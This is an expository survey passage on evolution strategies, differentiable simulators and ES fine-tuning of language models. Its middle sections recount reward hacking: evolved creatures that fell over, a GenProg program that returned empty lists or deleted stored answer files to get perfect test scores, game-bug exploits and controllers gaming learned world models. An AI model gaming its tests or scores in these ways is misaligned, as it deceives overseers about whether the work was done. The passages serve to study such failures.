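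A small experiment by Vicol and colleagues separates truncation bias from the problem of a jagged loss. They tuned a learning-rate schedule for a toy problem with many local optima. They included real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which has no truncation bias because it carries derivatives forward through the whole computation.

| Method | Truncation bias | Smooths the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
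| Truncated backpropagation | Yes | No | Stuck in a poor region |
| RTRL | No | No | Stuck in a poor region |
| Truncated ES | Yes | Yes | Further, but still held back by bias |
| PES | No | Yes | A substantially better solution |

On a learned optimizer, PES also reached lower losses than truncated ES and gave more consistent results from different starting points. With 1,000 inner steps and windows of four, PES can make 250 updates in the time that full-length ES needs for one. On the simulated Swimmer robot, PES matched ES with full episodes while using slightly less simulation, and truncated ES failed. PES could also tune a learning-rate schedule directly for accuracy, which backpropagation cannot differentiate.

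### Contacts, friction and stiff springs

Robots make contact with objects when they walk or handle things, and contact is hard to differentiate because a small change in motion can make the outcome jump. For example, a ball that just clears a wall lands far away, while one thrown slightly lower bounces back. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) study how such jumps affect training.

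They compare two estimates of the same smoothed slope. The first backpropagates through the simulator for each random sample and averages the results. The second is REINFORCE, which may backpropagate through the policy but never through the simulator. The comparison is therefore about whether to differentiate the physics, not whether to use backpropagation at all.

The first estimate fails on the step-shaped reward from the first section. Every sampled derivative is zero, so their average is zero too, while REINFORCE still gives the right slope on average. The variance of the sampled derivatives is also zero, so it doesn't indicate that the estimate is wrong.

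Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps, which makes the average derivative correct in theory, but a limited number of samples may miss the ramp. With a ramp 0.001 wide and σ = 1, only about one sample in 2,500 lands on it, and the slope there is 1,000. A batch of 100 samples misses the ramp 96% of the time, in which case the estimated gradient is zero, with zero measured variance. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. More realistic friction requires a narrower ramp, which makes the problem worse.

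Stiffness causes a different problem, high variance in the backpropagated gradient. If a simulator models contact as a very stiff spring, a tiny change in position produces a large change in force, so the derivatives are large and vary widely between samples. The variance of REINFORCE does not grow with the size of these derivatives. Chaos can also increase the variance of backpropagated gradients. For a simulated double pendulum, this variance overtook that of REINFORCE as the simulation got longer.

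| Task | Main difficulty | Gradients through the simulator | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball as far as possible, with a wall in the way | A jump and a flat region | Stuck on the flat region | Found the best throw |
| Hit a pivoting bar with a ball | A slight change makes the ball miss | Went past the edge and never recovered | Stopped at a safe distance from the edge |
| Push one block with another, soft contact | Little | Better | Worse |
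| The same task, stiff contact | High variance | Worse | Better |
| Move an object by friction | A jump when contact is lost | Fast at first, then much worse | Succeeded |
| Bounce balls to a target with a paddle | Jumps at impact | Missed many balls | Succeeded |

These systems are small and simple, and Suh and colleagues chose several of them to expose particular weaknesses. Both methods had noise, so noise doesn't explain the differences.

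### Mixing the two estimates

Weighting the estimates by variance, as Metz and colleagues did for learned optimizers, can fail at a jump. An exact gradient of zero with zero variance would get all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore add a safeguard. Their estimate is

α · (gradient through the simulator) + (1 − α) · (REINFORCE),

where α is between 0 and 1. They choose the α that gives the lowest variance, subject to the condition

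e + αB ≤ γ.

Here B is the distance between the two estimates, e is a bound on the likely error of REINFORCE, and γ is the largest error the user will accept. If the estimates differ greatly, α has to fall. If there are too few samples to guarantee the chosen accuracy, α is zero and the method uses REINFORCE alone. In the tasks above, the mixture generally did about as well as the better of the two estimates, and slightly better in the friction and paddle tasks.

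In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and found that the safeguard needs careful tuning. Their γ values ranged from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. With few samples, the method often fell back on REINFORCE even where exact gradients would have worked better.

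They propose a simpler test for jumps, which checks whether the sampled gradients vary enough to account for the variation in scores. With noise centred on a jump from 0 to 1, half the samples score 0 and half score 1, yet every gradient is zero. The gradients don't account for the variation in scores, so the program switches to REINFORCE. The same setting worked on all the tasks from the original paper.

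Onoda and colleagues then tried three standard simulated robots, making the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times stiffer for the one-legged Hopper. The safeguard did no better than ordinary variance weighting. Calculating the weights separately for each time step and each part of the action gave the best results for both robots. Variance therefore seems to be a bigger problem than bias in these tasks, though bias was clearly harmful in the tasks built around jumps. For Ant, exact gradients and REINFORCE each struggled alone, which supports combining them rather than giving up derivatives.

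### When exact gradients are the better choice

Exact gradients have a large advantage when a smooth system has many adjustable parameters. Suppose an engineer wants to find 10,000 stiffness values that reproduce the movement of a piece of cloth. Finite differences would need about 10,000 extra simulations to estimate the gradient, while backpropagation needs one backward pass. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable simulation, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that the backward pass needs the simulation's earlier states, but programs can save memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest.

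ES can also need more computation as the number of parameters grows, so backpropagation is usually better for short or stable computations with reliable derivatives, including most ordinary neural-network training. Designers of neural networks can also change the network to keep gradients from exploding or vanishing. The LSTM, a type of network for processing sequences, was designed to do this. Designers of robot simulators have less freedom, because controllers trained in a simulator with unrealistically soft contacts may fail on a real robot.

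The phrase "exact gradient" can be ambiguous. Many simulators solve equations approximately at each step, so a program can differentiate either the solver's calculations or the equations themselves. Shu and colleagues compared the two for a chain of stiff springs and found that the gradients were nearly perpendicular. In a separate test with softer springs, however, the choice barely affected the final result once the solver made at least two passes per step.

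Robotics researchers have recently tried to keep the efficiency of exact gradients while avoiding their failures. *DiffContact* (2026) describes SHAC, which backpropagates through a short stretch of simulation and uses a second network to estimate the reward after that. A later method, AHAC, adjusts the length of the stretch to avoid stiff contacts. Exact gradients have worked well for flying robots, which do not have to make and break contact with the ground. Researchers have transferred quadrotor controllers trained this way to real hardware.

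For robots that do make contact, *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) keeps stiff contacts in the simulation but smooths the gradients by adding random variation around each contact. The paper reports that a controller trained this way worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, and claims this was the first time a humanoid controller trained in a differentiable simulator had done so. The method uses the averaging that helps ES, but still backpropagates through the physics.

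Research on learned optimizers still uses PES. *Celo2* (2026) combines it with artificially varied training tasks and reports optimizers that match or beat Adam on various problems. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) saves partly trained networks in a buffer so that outer training can resume from them, and analyses when PES gradients remain unbiased despite these restarts. Its tests include image classification and language modelling. Such methods usually combine gradient-free and gradient-based training, because PES trains the optimizer and backpropagation computes the gradients that the optimizer turns into updates.

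## Evolved controllers that exploited games and simulators

In most of the cases so far, the behaviour that the designers wanted had the best possible score. But gradient-free search also exploits misspecified scores, which researchers have known since at least the 1990s.

### Falling creatures and empty lists

Researchers rarely publish these failures, because they usually correct the scoring function and report only the final experiment. Lehman, Clune and colleagues therefore asked people who work with evolutionary algorithms for their stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

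One of the oldest examples comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further. For example, a rigid tower 20 metres tall moves its centre 10 metres sideways as it topples, so it averages 1 metre per second without taking a step. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed.

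Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were almost ten times higher, but they still weren't jumping.

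GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and to the others in its population.

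In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Almost immediately, he got programs that scored near-perfectly by applying an enormous braking force. The force was too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero and calculated no stress.

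Sims's towers obeyed the simulated physics, so the fault was in the score. Feldt's score was reasonable, but his simulator calculated the force wrongly. Exploiting either kind of fault can be easier than solving the task. For example, falling over requires only a tall body, whereas walking requires several joints to move in the right order. Krcah's second attempt shows that a repaired score can have a new loophole.

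These stories can't show how often evolution exploits a faulty score, because people chose which ones to submit, Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues judge from experience that a mismatch between score and intention is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers. They suggest a survey to measure how often such surprises happen.

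Collections of anecdotes also can't show whether evolution or gradient-based training produces exploits more often. Suppose one method has produced 40 such stories in 100,000 experiments and another 20 in 10,000. The first has twice as many stories, but its rate is 0.04%, compared with 0.2% for the second. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the first collection, presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, many of them about reinforcement learning. It confirms that exploits aren't unique to evolution, but it doesn't give rates either.

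### Two exploits in Q*bert

Q*bert is an Atari game in which the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained networks with 1.7 million parameters to play it and seven other games, using a simpler ES than OpenAI's. Each update ranked 798 noisy copies of the network by their scores in one episode, then replaced the network with an average of the best 50 copies, weighted toward those that ranked higher.

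In one solution, the player collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life, while Lehman and colleagues write that a bug kept the game from counting the death. In both accounts, the score kept rising although the player made no progress in the game.

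The second solution used a bug that the game's original developers had not known about. The player finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink, but the game did not advance to the next level. It awarded the player close to a million points before the episode reached its time limit, compared with a previous best score of around 24,000.

This exploit was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes with slightly different starts. The humanoid experiments showed that an ES can favour networks that tolerate changes to their parameters, but here the ES still found an exploit that usually failed when the start of the game changed.

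ES also got stuck in poor strategies in other games. In the racing game Enduro, for example, it learned to accelerate down the middle of the road and bounce off the cars in front. Given these failures and only three training runs per game, the results don't show that ES is especially good at finding loopholes.

Differences in how researchers process rewards make the comparison with gradient-based agents even harder. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip rewards, limiting how much any single event can count. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they noticed that their agents therefore concentrated on the events worth the most points, sometimes at the expense of the main goal. Some differences between the exploits of ES and those of other agents may come from whether rewards were clipped rather than from the optimizer.

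### A controller trained inside a learned copy of a game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a controller inside a neural network's imitation of a game and then tested it in the real game. This provides a measurement that anecdotes seldom include, of how far a score was from the truth.

Take Cover is a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of more than 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task.

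The system has three components:

- The vision model (V) compresses each picture of the game into 64 numbers. It has about 4.4 million parameters.
- The memory model (M) takes these numbers and the player's action, then predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. It has about 1.7 million parameters and keeps an internal state that summarizes what has happened so far.
- The controller (C) chooses an action from the 64 numbers and M's internal state. It has only 1,088 parameters.

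Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained V and M on them with backpropagation. They then trained C with CMA-ES, using M in place of the real game. The proxy objective was survival time inside M, and the true objective was survival time in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing and made fireballs disappear as they began to form, neither of which is possible in the real game.

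Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the world model M was easy to exploit. M had learned from random play, so its predictions could be wrong in situations that random players rarely reach. The controller C could also read M's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for C to find movements that caused M to make errors in C's favour.

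### What randomness changes

M assigns probabilities to several possible continuations, and the program picks one at random. A setting called the temperature (τ) controls how random the choice is. Under the usual formula, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ), so a low temperature makes likely events more likely and rare events rarer.

Suppose M gives a 5% chance that a monster is about to throw a fireball and a 95% chance that it is not. At τ = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, the chance of a fireball falls to about 0.3%, and at τ = 0.1 it is about one in six trillion. At τ = 1.3, it rises to about 9%.

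Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives the average survival time, with the spread between episodes after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
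| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the time limit inside the model but did no better than random play in the real game. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 scored less than half as much as these inside the model but survived more than five times as long in the real game. It also beat the top public leaderboard score of 820.

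At τ = 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Good and bad controllers all scored close to the maximum, so CMA-ES had no information about which ones could dodge. This result is not quite an exploit, and the vanishing fireballs are a clearer case because the controller's own movements made them disappear.

Randomness helps with both problems. It brings back rare events such as new fireballs, which gives the controller something to learn from. It also makes errors in M harder to exploit, because an exploit works only if M responds predictably to certain movements. Dodging works over a wider range of responses, so it earns a better average score.

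Too much randomness makes the simulated game too difficult to learn from. Fireballs move erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no apparent reason, so the score depends more on luck. At τ = 1.3, the score in the real game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task, although the results varied less from episode to episode.

The two controllers that did worst in the real game scored highest inside the model, so the right temperature would have been hard to choose without the real game. Each temperature creates a different simulated game and therefore a different proxy, so the table doesn't show how overoptimization of a single proxy progresses.

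### Policy gradients exploit learned models too

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed overoptimization directly, with gradient-based training. They trained controllers for MuJoCo robots inside a neural network that predicts how a robot's state changes after each action. The "real" environment in this case was the MuJoCo simulator. The basic procedure was as follows:

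1. Run the controller in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Train the model on all the recordings so far.
3. Improve the controller inside the model until its predicted score stops rising.
4. Go back to step 1.

With a single model of the Swimmer robot, the predicted score rose during step 3 while the real score fell. Training pushed the controller towards states with few recordings, where the model's errors raised the predicted score. Standard protections against overfitting don't solve this problem, because they are designed for models that face the same kinds of states as in their training data.

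Kurutach and colleagues first backpropagated through the model's predictions, then switched to TRPO, which uses the model only to generate results. TRPO was more stable and produced better controllers, but those controllers still exploited the model. The Swimmer result comes from TRPO. The controllers produced by CMA-ES exploited M without backpropagation through the controller or the model. A controller can therefore learn to exploit a simulator whether or not the optimizer uses the simulator's derivatives.

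The remedy was to train several models with different starting parameters and a different order of training data. At each step, the program picked one of them at random to predict the next state. If an exploit works in only one of five models and needs ten steps in a row, the chance that the program picks that model all ten times is about one in ten million. The program also stopped training the controller when fewer than 70% of the models predicted an improvement. Performance improved as the number of models rose to 5, 10 and 20.

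This method makes the simulator less predictable, as a higher temperature does, but it adds most of the uncertainty where the models disagree, which tends to be where data is scarce. The random choice mattered, since using the average or median of the predictions instead did not prevent overfitting on the HalfCheetah robot. A random choice still can't protect against an error that all the models share.

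### Exploitation of newer learned simulators

Some learned simulators now generate video of what a robot would see after each action. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the central risk of training policies in these simulators is that the policies will exploit them.

A theoretical paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), suggests that better models will not remove the risk entirely. Let V(A) be the true expected reward of policy A, and let V̂(A) be the reward that the model predicts. A model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

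V̂(A) > V̂(B) but V(A) < V(B).

The paper proves that such exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The definition does not depend on how the policies are trained, so it applies to both evolution and gradient-based training. But it requires only one wrongly ranked pair of policies, and training may never reach policy A. The paper also derives a length limit for simulated episodes within which training can avoid a less strict form of exploitation.

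Prediction errors accumulate over longer simulated episodes. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. *WoVR* (2026) describes how this affects robot policies trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with others in a group. Early errors can lead a video model to show a success where the real robot would fail, and training then rewards the actions that led to this false success. *WoVR* therefore starts many simulated episodes close to the decisive moments, so that fewer errors build up first. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalizes stretches of simulated experience in which the predictions are badly wrong.

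Short predictions may also explain why *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation. It uses gradients to plan actions inside a learned model and makes a new plan after every step. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly. The test covered only this task, with three training runs of ten episodes each. It shows that using gradients with a learned model doesn't always lead to large errors, but not that this method would be safe on longer or harder tasks.

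Exploitation can be hard to notice. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy trained in a learned model of a ten-hero battle game, with simulated episodes of 1,400 steps, gradually learned to stop fighting. In real games, its kills, deaths and wins fell together, but no measurement inside the model revealed this.

The paper's first remedy is to keep retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, which show the situations the policy now gets into. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed a similar loop for difficult tasks. The second remedy is to limit how far the policy's action probabilities can move, as measured by KL divergence, from those of the policy with the best record in real games. A new policy replaces that one only if it wins in further real games.

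World-VLA-Loop, a method for robots, also retrains its model on the changing policy's behaviour. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), it does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) deliberately looks for such failures by training the simulator against a policy chosen to maximise the gap between predicted and real reward.

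Learned simulators can be useful despite these problems. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* cites World-Gymnast, in which reinforcement learning inside a video model improved robot policies more than supervised fine-tuning or training in a conventional simulator did.

### More capable agents and misspecified rewards

A perfect simulator does not fix a wrong reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the effects of a misspecified reward change as agents become more capable. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments and paired each proxy with a true reward that they used only for evaluation. They trained all the agents with gradient-based methods, including PPO and SAC. The main experiments varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

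The table gives one example from each environment.

| Environment | Proxy | True objective | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a motorway | High average speed | Short journeys and little acceleration | Stopped the merging cars |
| COVID restrictions | Low health and economic costs | The same, plus low political cost | Imposed restrictions earlier |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Low health risk | Low total cost to the patient | Gave more insulin, which cost more |
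| Riverraid, an Atari flying game | Survive while shooting little | High game score | Survived longer and scored more |

In the traffic example, suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one wants to join. If it merges, it drives at 20 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 27, so the average speed is 26.7. If it stops on the slip road, the average is 28.5, but the car's passengers never arrive. Agents with small networks learned to merge, while those with larger networks learned to stop.

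For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these cases, the drop was sudden, because the agents switched strategies once their networks reached a certain size. This made it hard to predict what larger networks would do from the behavior of small ones. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, but agents sometimes exploited them anyway.

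Whether some of these cases count as failures depends on what the designers choose as the true objective. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk, and their behaviour was a failure only because Pan and colleagues chose cost as the true objective. The stopped car is more clearly a failure. In Riverraid, larger networks improved both the proxy and the true reward, so greater capability does not always lead to reward hacking. But some of these gradient-trained agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting, just as the evolved Q*bert players exploited a bug in their game.

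Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training. In another Riverraid test, the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, but with further training the true reward fell. If training had stopped earlier, the same algorithm would have produced an agent that looked better behaved.

An optimizer that is too weak to find an exploit may also be too weak to learn the intended task, which complicates any comparison between evolution and gradient-based training. A fair comparison would give several optimizers the same flawed scorer and measure their true rewards at equal proxy scores.

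## Fine-tuning language models: accuracy, forgetting and drift

For a long time, researchers used evolution strategies (ES) only on networks with up to a few million parameters. Language models have billions, and in the worst case the compute needed for gradient-free training grows with that number. MeZO had successfully fine-tuned whole language models, but most attempts to evolve them changed only a small part, such as 325 parameters in the last layer or up to 1,600 in an add-on module.

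In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) instead used ES to fine-tune every parameter of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained model to a task. (This is a different team from the Qiu and colleagues in the first section.) Qiu, Gan and colleagues first released their results in 2025, and other researchers have since disputed whether ES is more accurate than policy gradients and how much it damages a model's other abilities.

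### Running an evolution strategy on a language model

The procedure is close to the one that Salimans and colleagues used for Atari games:

1. Draw 30 random seeds. Each seed generates a noise vector ε with one entry per parameter.
2. For each seed, add σε to the model's parameters, layer by layer, overwriting the original values.
3. Let the altered model answer a batch of problems, and record its average reward R.
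4. Generate the same noise again from the seed and subtract it, which restores the model.
5. Normalize the 30 rewards: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
6. Update θ ← θ + α · (1/30) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ, again generating each noise vector from its seed.

Storing seeds instead of noise vectors saves memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 30 stored noise vectors would take up 480 gigabytes. If the program stores seeds and changes the model one layer at a time, it needs extra space for only one layer.

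The altered models use greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the same parameters always give the same answer to a given prompt. All the randomness comes from changing the parameters. Policy gradient methods instead add noise to the actions by sampling tokens.

For most experiments, Qiu and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and α to 0.0005. They left out several refinements, including mirrored pairs and ranked scores. Their population of 30 was the biggest surprise, because researchers had often used populations of thousands to train far smaller networks with ES.

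### The dispute over Countdown

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 87 from 2, 5, 9 and 40 with 9 × 5 + 40 + 2.

The main alternative to ES here is GRPO, a policy-gradient method. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers and normalizes each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. ES normalizes rewards in the same way, but to compare different models rather than answers from one model.

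Qiu and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen and Llama families. On all seven, ES beat PPO and every version of GRPO, outscoring the best of them by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. They used the same ES settings throughout but tuned the learning rate and the KL penalty separately for each reinforcement learning run.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the original study's ES implementation but took GRPO from VERL, a reinforcement learning library. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared the methods on newer models in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved after training.

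| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 13.9–31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 13.0–14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qiu and colleagues | 51.6 | 38.8–47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hoy and colleagues | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 74.5 | 69.2 |

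(The ranges cover several versions of GRPO. The Qwen3-4B figures are averages over three runs.)

For Llama-3.2-1B, two teams got nearly the same result with ES, but one team's GRPO result was more than twice the other's. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, both methods scored much higher in the second study, so the teams probably also trained or tested their models differently. Abdi and colleagues reported the peak validation accuracy of each run. They suggest that differences in GRPO implementation, settings and evaluation could explain the conflicting results, but they did not test these explanations separately.

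The implementation can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. In the original study, two implementations of GRPO scored 14.8% and 27.8% on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a gap twice as large as the one between ES and the best GRPO variant. Abdi and colleagues write that ES came within three or four points of GRPO on both of their models, but ES was 22 points behind with Llama on Countdown.

ES can evidently learn this puzzle about as well as GRPO in some setups, but it may need many more attempts. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, ES made 100 updates, each using 30 models' answers to 200 problems, for a total of 600,000 answers. GRPO made 20 passes through 200 problems with eight answers per problem, for a total of 32,000. GRPO also has to backpropagate, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in answers.

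### Mathematics and other tasks

The two methods are closer on mathematics. Abdi and colleagues trained on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and OlympiadBench. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO led by about three to four points on each, scoring 63.2% to ES's 59.1% on MATH, for example. With Llama-3.2-1B, ES was slightly ahead on GSM8K and slightly behind on the other two.

Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MATH problems. They compared it with published models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO. The last column gives the range over three saved versions of the ES model.

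| Test | Before training | GRPO | PPO | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 20.0–33.3 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 62.7 | 54.2–62.7 |
| MATH500 | 53.0 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 76.6–80.6 |
| Minerva Math | 8.8 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0–33.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 41.9 | 39.7–41.2 |

ES performs roughly as well as the other methods here. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so scores from 20.0% to 33.3% represent six to ten correct answers. The PPO model was also trained on different data. Qiu and colleagues also report large gains on two kinds of puzzle, from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku and from 0.2% to 29.5% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, but they give no reinforcement learning baseline for either.

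Hoy and colleagues found that whether ES outperforms GRPO can depend on how long ES runs. On chemistry questions, ES scored 68.1% after 100 updates and 76.5% after 300, compared with 74.9% for GRPO. After 300 updates, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four of their tasks, but the longer training also weakened the model's other abilities.

### EGGROLL: cheaper noise for larger populations

In ordinary ES, every member of the population has its own complete set of altered weights. A graphics processor spends most of its time moving these weights, which makes large populations slow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduces this time with a method called EGGROLL.

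Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns. The noise is their product,

E = ABᵀ/√r,

where r is called the rank. With r = 1, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The altered layer turns an input x into

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx).

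All members of the population share W, so the processor can multiply their inputs by W in one batch and then add a correction for each member, which takes little compute. For billion-parameter models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. The combined update can still change W in many directions because it sums every member's different noise matrix.

EGGROLL also outperformed GRPO on RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reaching 35% on Countdown while GRPO reached 23% in the same time on the same hardware. The processor could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL because it is a recurrent model, which needs little memory per answer. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally.

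Training from scratch took far more computation. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model that works only with 8-bit integers. With a population of about a million, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained with backpropagation on equally large batches, but training took about 180 times as many processor-hours. A population of two, as in MeZO, did much worse. This fits the earlier argument that gradient-free methods are better suited to fine-tuning a capable model than to training a new one.

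Rank-1 noise covers only a tiny part of the possible changes to a matrix, so it might move the parameters in the wrong direction. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that EGGROLL's average update is not exactly the gradient of the smoothed score, and constructs an example in which rank-1 noise pushes the parameters away from a maximum. If the score is a quadratic function of the parameters, the average update equals that gradient exactly. For other smooth scores, the main error from the low rank is proportional to σ²/r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank-1 noise gives updates with only 0.098% more variance than ordinary ES.

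In the experiments, raising the rank from 1 to 8 brought no reliable benefit and made each update 12% to 25% slower. Raising the noise scale σ from 0.001 to 0.004 had a much larger effect, reducing the average reward by 70% to 100%.

Kaya and Hashemi also propose LOO-ROLL, a version of EGGROLL that evaluates each noise matrix once instead of twice in a mirrored pair. It subtracts the average score of the rest of the population from each score, much like a baseline in REINFORCE. In about 29 hours, LOO-ROLL completed 523 updates of a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 200 for EGGROLL, and raised accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 44.7% to 52.8%. The two methods had similar results when they used the same number of updates and the same number of evaluations per update, so the gain comes from fitting more updates into the same time.

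### Improvement when every altered model is worse

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that ES can improve a model even when none of the altered models it tries beats the current one. The paper shares several authors with the original language-model study.

Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 500 updates on Countdown and on a small version of Sudoku. At each update, they scored 30 altered models and the unaltered model, called the parent, on the same 800 problems. Early in training, many of the altered models beat the parent. Later almost none did, but the parent kept improving.

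This is possible because the update formula doesn't include the parent's score. Suppose the parent solves 70% of the problems and three altered models solve 58%, 60% and 62%. Their average is 60%, so their normalized rewards are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The update moves the parent away from the noise that produced the 58% model and towards the noise that produced the 62% model, although both models are worse than the parent.

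In a model with billions of parameters, all the noise vectors have almost exactly the same length. Late in training, nearly any change of that length reduces accuracy by a similar amount, but the differences between the scores still contain information about which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 random directions, each at several distances from the parent. Directions that did relatively well at a long distance also tended to do relatively well at a short one.

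The update is much shorter than the noise vectors it is based on, because averaging 30 of them cancels much of their length. With α equal to half of σ, as in these runs, the update is about 11 times shorter than each noise vector. If the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the distance moved, the update causes a loss 120 times smaller. When the altered models lose 12 points on average, the new parent would then lose only 0.1 points, which progress in the useful direction can easily make up for.

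Averaging also helps explain why a population of 30 is enough. The improvement per update rose with population size but levelled off at around 30. Larger populations remove more random movement, but this makes little difference once the remaining movement hardly reduces accuracy. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each update still moves a 7-billion-parameter model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

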